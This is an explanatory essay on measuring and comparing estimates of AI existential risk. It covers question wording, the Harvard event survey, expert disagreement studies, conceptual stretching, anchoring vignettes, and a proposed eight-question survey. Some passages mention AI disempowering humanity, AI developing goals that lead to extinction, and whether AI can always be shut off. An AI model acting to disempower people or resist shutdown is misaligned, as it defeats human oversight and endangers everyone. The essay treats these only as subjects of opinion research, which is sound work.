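Maria's highest answer is 430 times her lowest, although she hasn't changed her mind. Even without the early deadline and the question on obsolescence, her answers range from 2% to 27%. Six headlines based on her answers could make her sound like anyone from a sceptic to someone who expects disaster.

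A single question can't even show which of two people is more worried. Daniel gives extinction 4% and disempowerment 1%. He looks twice as worried as Maria if the question is about extinction by 2100 (4% to her 2%), but half as worried if it is about extinction or disempowerment (5% to her 10%).

A researcher who asks Maria several of the questions can work out her beliefs from her answers. Subtracting 2% from 10% gives her probability of disempowerment, and dividing 10% by 12.5% gives her 80% chance of advanced AI. This doesn't work if a different person answers each question, as is usual when readers compare published surveys.

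### A borrowed question at Harvard

The organisers of the Harvard event adapted AI Impacts' general question, and their survey shows how much small changes can matter. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The talk was based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, reports that 89 people answered the survey both before and after the talk.

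Their mean answer before the talk was about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, but the two studies differed in respondents, condition and answer format.

The instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" could have had a large effect on the audience's answers. A listener who puts the risk at 50% without intervention and 10% with it, and thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody intervenes, has an unconditional estimate of 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 26%. Nobody asked the audience how likely intervention was, so a reader can't make this correction with real figures.

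The seven answer ranges distort low answers. To calculate averages, the organisers replaced each range with its midpoint. A person who would have written 5%, the researchers' median, had to choose "5–20%", which counted as 12.5%. If AI Impacts had used these ranges in 2023, its median would have been two and a half times as high with no change in anyone's opinion. An estimate of one in a million would have counted as 2.5%.

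The organisers copied the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording can't explain these gaps, but differences in who was asked and when could.

Comparing the audience with itself is much stronger, since the same people answered the same questions about an hour apart. Twenty-nine of the 89 moved to a higher range and six moved to a lower one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped partly because it was calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, so it could only move in large steps. Some people may also have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what he thought, although the poll was anonymous.

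### Is the disagreement mostly verbal?

If one person can give such different answers, perhaps the groups that seem to disagree about AI actually expect much the same future. For their disagreement to be mostly verbal in this way, three things would have to be true:

1. People use the same words for different outcomes.
2. Those who report high probabilities tend to use the words more broadly.
3. People who consider the same outcome over the same period give roughly the same probability.

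There is plenty of evidence that people use the same words differently. This is a problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence as well as forecasts of doom. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. They may both be right, and their disagreement would be verbal, since the computer scientist means the first working system and the economist means a change in the whole economy.

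The evidence that worried people use broader meanings is much weaker. Some of the highest figures insiders gave in September 2026 were for the narrowest outcome. Irving's 50% and Williams's conditional 70% were both for the death of everyone, while Amodei's older 25% was for things going "really, really badly". These figures don't fit the idea that large numbers come from loose definitions, but they come from only a few people who chose to speak out, so they can't settle the matter.

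The idea that people agree once they consider the same outcome is the least supported. The concerned and sceptical forecasters nearly agreed about a wider set of outcomes over a thousand years, but when they used the same definition of existential catastrophe, their final estimates for 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Their near-agreement on the wider question doesn't show that they disagreed on the narrower one only because they used words differently, just as two doctors can agree that a patient will probably die within thirty years and disagree about whether the patient will survive the week.

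Eight weeks of discussion should also have exposed any misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society would respond, none of which concerns the meaning of "existential".

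In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to extract arguments about AI and sort the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For each pair that conflicted, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which did not depend on any other disagreement.

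On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. The remaining 4% or so were about definitions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

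The 4% figure probably understates verbal confusion. The models were used to find incompatible claims about the same proposition. If one guest says that doom is likely and means a loss of power, and another says that it is unlikely and means extinction, their claims are compatible, so a careful analysis would not record a conflict. About 18% of the pairs on existential risk did not conflict, and in some of these, people may have been talking past each other. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models inferred them. Counting disagreements also doesn't show how much each one contributes to a gap in probabilities.

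Still, the method can find disputes in which definitions matter more. When guests argued about AI companions, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs conflicted directly, and more of the disagreement was about what counts as a real human relationship. (That sample was small, and the excess of disagreements over definitions and values could be chance.)

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts, gives similar results. It defined general AI throughout as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts still fell into two camps, one that saw future AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Asked whether we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, and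 safety researchers averaged 1.29. That question is plainly not about definitions, though the exact gap is uncertain because the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

Different definitions can therefore explain much of the gap between two published figures, as Maria's answers show, but they may not explain most of the disagreement between two groups. The evidence is best for extinction this century, and on that question the groups expect different things to happen. For "doom" and "catastrophe", nobody has collected the data needed to tell how much disagreement would remain under a shared definition.

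### Stretched concepts and valid measures

Political scientists faced a version of this problem when they began comparing countries worldwide. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained that his colleagues had made their terms fit more countries by making them vaguer. He called this conceptual stretching, which makes a term cover more cases but leaves it less informative about each one.

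A writer can honestly widen a concept by removing some of its conditions and admitting that it now means less. Mair (2008) says we have to "lighten" our concepts so that "they may travel farther". If we drop both the permanence and the reference to humanity from "the permanent loss of humanity's future", we get "the loss of something's survival". This lighter concept covers the partition of Poland, but readers can no longer assume that an existential threat is permanent or endangers everyone. A writer stretches the concept by applying the term to Poland while letting readers keep those assumptions.

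In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's people and humanity can eventually recover. The forecasting tournament also used 10% but counted only deaths, so a reader could easily think the two thresholds were the same. Grey and Segerie's examples for AI include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which they say killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so the pandemic qualifies only if the 10% includes people who fell ill and survived.

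Sartori also insisted that researchers have to form a concept before they can measure it, because a quantity is always a quantity of something. The AI accident, One in ten and Extinction can all be ranked by number of deaths, but calling Comfortable dependence "less catastrophic" than a pandemic requires some other scale, such as loss of freedom. In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) later used the name "cat-dogs" for categories that lump together things too different to support any general conclusion. An average of p(doom) figures is a cat-dog if some of the figures are for extinction and others are for any bad outcome.

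Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, offer a way to find where a measure has gone wrong. They separate four levels, which fit the AI Impacts survey like this:

- The *background concept* is everything people mean by existential risk.
- The *systematised concept* is the meaning that one group of researchers chooses. For AI Impacts, this is anything that would effectively end humanity, even with some people still alive.
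- The *indicator* is the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
- The *scores* are the answers, such as 5%.

A measure is valid if its scores capture the systematised concept. Someone who thinks AI Impacts should have studied only extinction is objecting to its choice of concept, and no rewording would satisfy them. AI Impacts could, however, rewrite the question to answer critics who point out that respondents understand "similarly" in different ways, because that is an objection to the indicator. Critics often combine the two complaints, which makes both harder to answer.

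Adcock and Collier also describe ways to check validity, such as asking whether a question covers the whole concept and nothing else, or whether two measures of the same concept agree. If respondents who give extinction a high probability tend to call it likely in words, that is some evidence that both questions are valid. If their answers about extinction just track their answers about unemployment, the extinction question may be measuring general unease about AI.

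### Anchoring vignettes

Even with a good question, one person may call "severe" what another calls "moderate". Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed a way to correct for this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. When they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, the Chinese respondents reported having more, although Mexicans could vote their government out and recently had. King and colleagues also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, including one of a man who could not vote and suffered in silence. Chinese respondents tended to rate these people's influence higher too. After King and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the Mexican respondents ranked as having more say.

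Researchers could use the seven test cases as vignettes, comparing where each respondent's answer falls relative to their ratings of the cases instead of comparing the raw numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben rate how bad they expect AI's long-run effects to be, from 1 (not bad) to 5 (as bad as possible), and both answer 3. They then rate some of the cases on the same scale. Ana rates One in ten, in which a pandemic kills 800 million people, at 3, and Ben rates it at 2. Ana therefore expects something about as bad as that pandemic, and Ben expects something worse.

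The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for the cases as for their own expectations, and that they understand each case as describing the same amount of harm. The AI accident, One in ten and Extinction suit the method fairly well, since most people would put them in that order, but Comfortable dependence does not. If Ana rates it 1 and Ben rates it 5, they are probably using the scale in the same way and disagreeing about whether self-government matters, so adjusting their answers would erase a real difference in values.

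A simpler and better use of the disputed cases is to ask respondents, after they have given a probability of "existential catastrophe", which of the seven cases they would count. If Ana counts only Extinction and Ben also counts Lasting tyranny and Comfortable dependence, they mean different things when they both answer 10%. Ben's probability of extinction could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The researcher can see this mismatch but can't correct for it, because Ben hasn't said how he divides his 10%.

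Vignettes could also help readers interpret vague answers in public polls. A pollster who offers "extremely small", "moderate" and "significant" risk as answers could ask respondents to rate an operation with a 5% chance of death on the same scale. If most people called that a significant risk, readers would better understand what respondents meant by a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. The comparison would be rough, since people may judge a risk to themselves differently from a risk to everyone.

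### Remedies and their costs

Survey designers can also make figures easier to compare by changing the questions.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate question for each outcome | How each person divides the probability | More time, and earlier questions can influence later answers |
| Randomised wordings | How much the wording changes the average answer | Fewer people per wording, and no way to correct one person's answer |
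| Printed definitions | Nothing by themselves, but they narrow the possible readings | Some people ignore them, and examples can sway the rest |
| Vignettes | How people use the scale, or which outcomes they count | More reading, and some cases divide people by their values |

Randomising the wording of a question makes a small survey's estimates less precise. If 1,500 people answer one yes-or-no question and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing them among three wordings leaves 500 for each and raises the margin to about 4.4. The margin for the difference between two wordings is about 6.2, so detecting an effect of three or four points requires many more people.

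Definitions are easy to include in a questionnaire and suit experts and paid forecasters, but Zhang and Dafoe's survey suggests that designers can't rely on the public to use them.

Asking about each outcome separately is the best choice for most surveys of experts. Later researchers can then combine the answers for the outcomes they count as existential, whether or not those include disempowerment. However, a long list of disasters may make all of them seem more likely. A designer can check for this by showing half the respondents the extinction question first.

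### A short questionnaire

The following eight questions would take an expert perhaps ten minutes. The introduction would explain that the questions cover what happens by the end of 2100, that AI "causes" an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and that answers can be any number from 0% to 100%, including decimals.

1. What is the chance that AI causes the death of every human being, with no survivors?
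2. What is the chance that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future to AI systems, while people are still alive?
3. What is the chance that a government or other group uses AI to gain permanent control of the world?
4. What is the chance that at least one of the outcomes in questions 1 to 3 happens?
5. What is the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years?
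6. What is the chance that unaided machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
7. Suppose that they do. What is the chance that AI causes the death of every human being, with no survivors?
8. Would you call each of these futures an existential catastrophe: yes, no or unsure? (Short descriptions of Near-extinction, Lasting tyranny, Comfortable dependence and Replacement follow, in random order.)

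Question 4 is there because the outcomes can overlap, as they would if a group ruled the world for decades before everyone died. The cases come last so that they don't influence the probability estimates.

The answers can also be checked for consistency. The answer to question 4 should be at least as high as the highest of the first three answers and no higher than their sum. The product of the answers to questions 6 and 7 should be no higher than the answer to question 1. An online survey could flag violations and let respondents revise their answers, but they might change whichever number was easiest to change. It would be better to keep the original answers as well and report how often they broke these rules.

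Even this list leaves some judgement to respondents. Because questions 2 and 3 use the word "permanent", respondents have to predict what happens long after 2100. They may also disagree about whether AI "caused" a war in which both sides used it. A pollster with room for only one question should probably choose the first. It leaves out futures in which people survive without power, but respondents will probably picture the same outcome when they read "the death of every human being, with no survivors".
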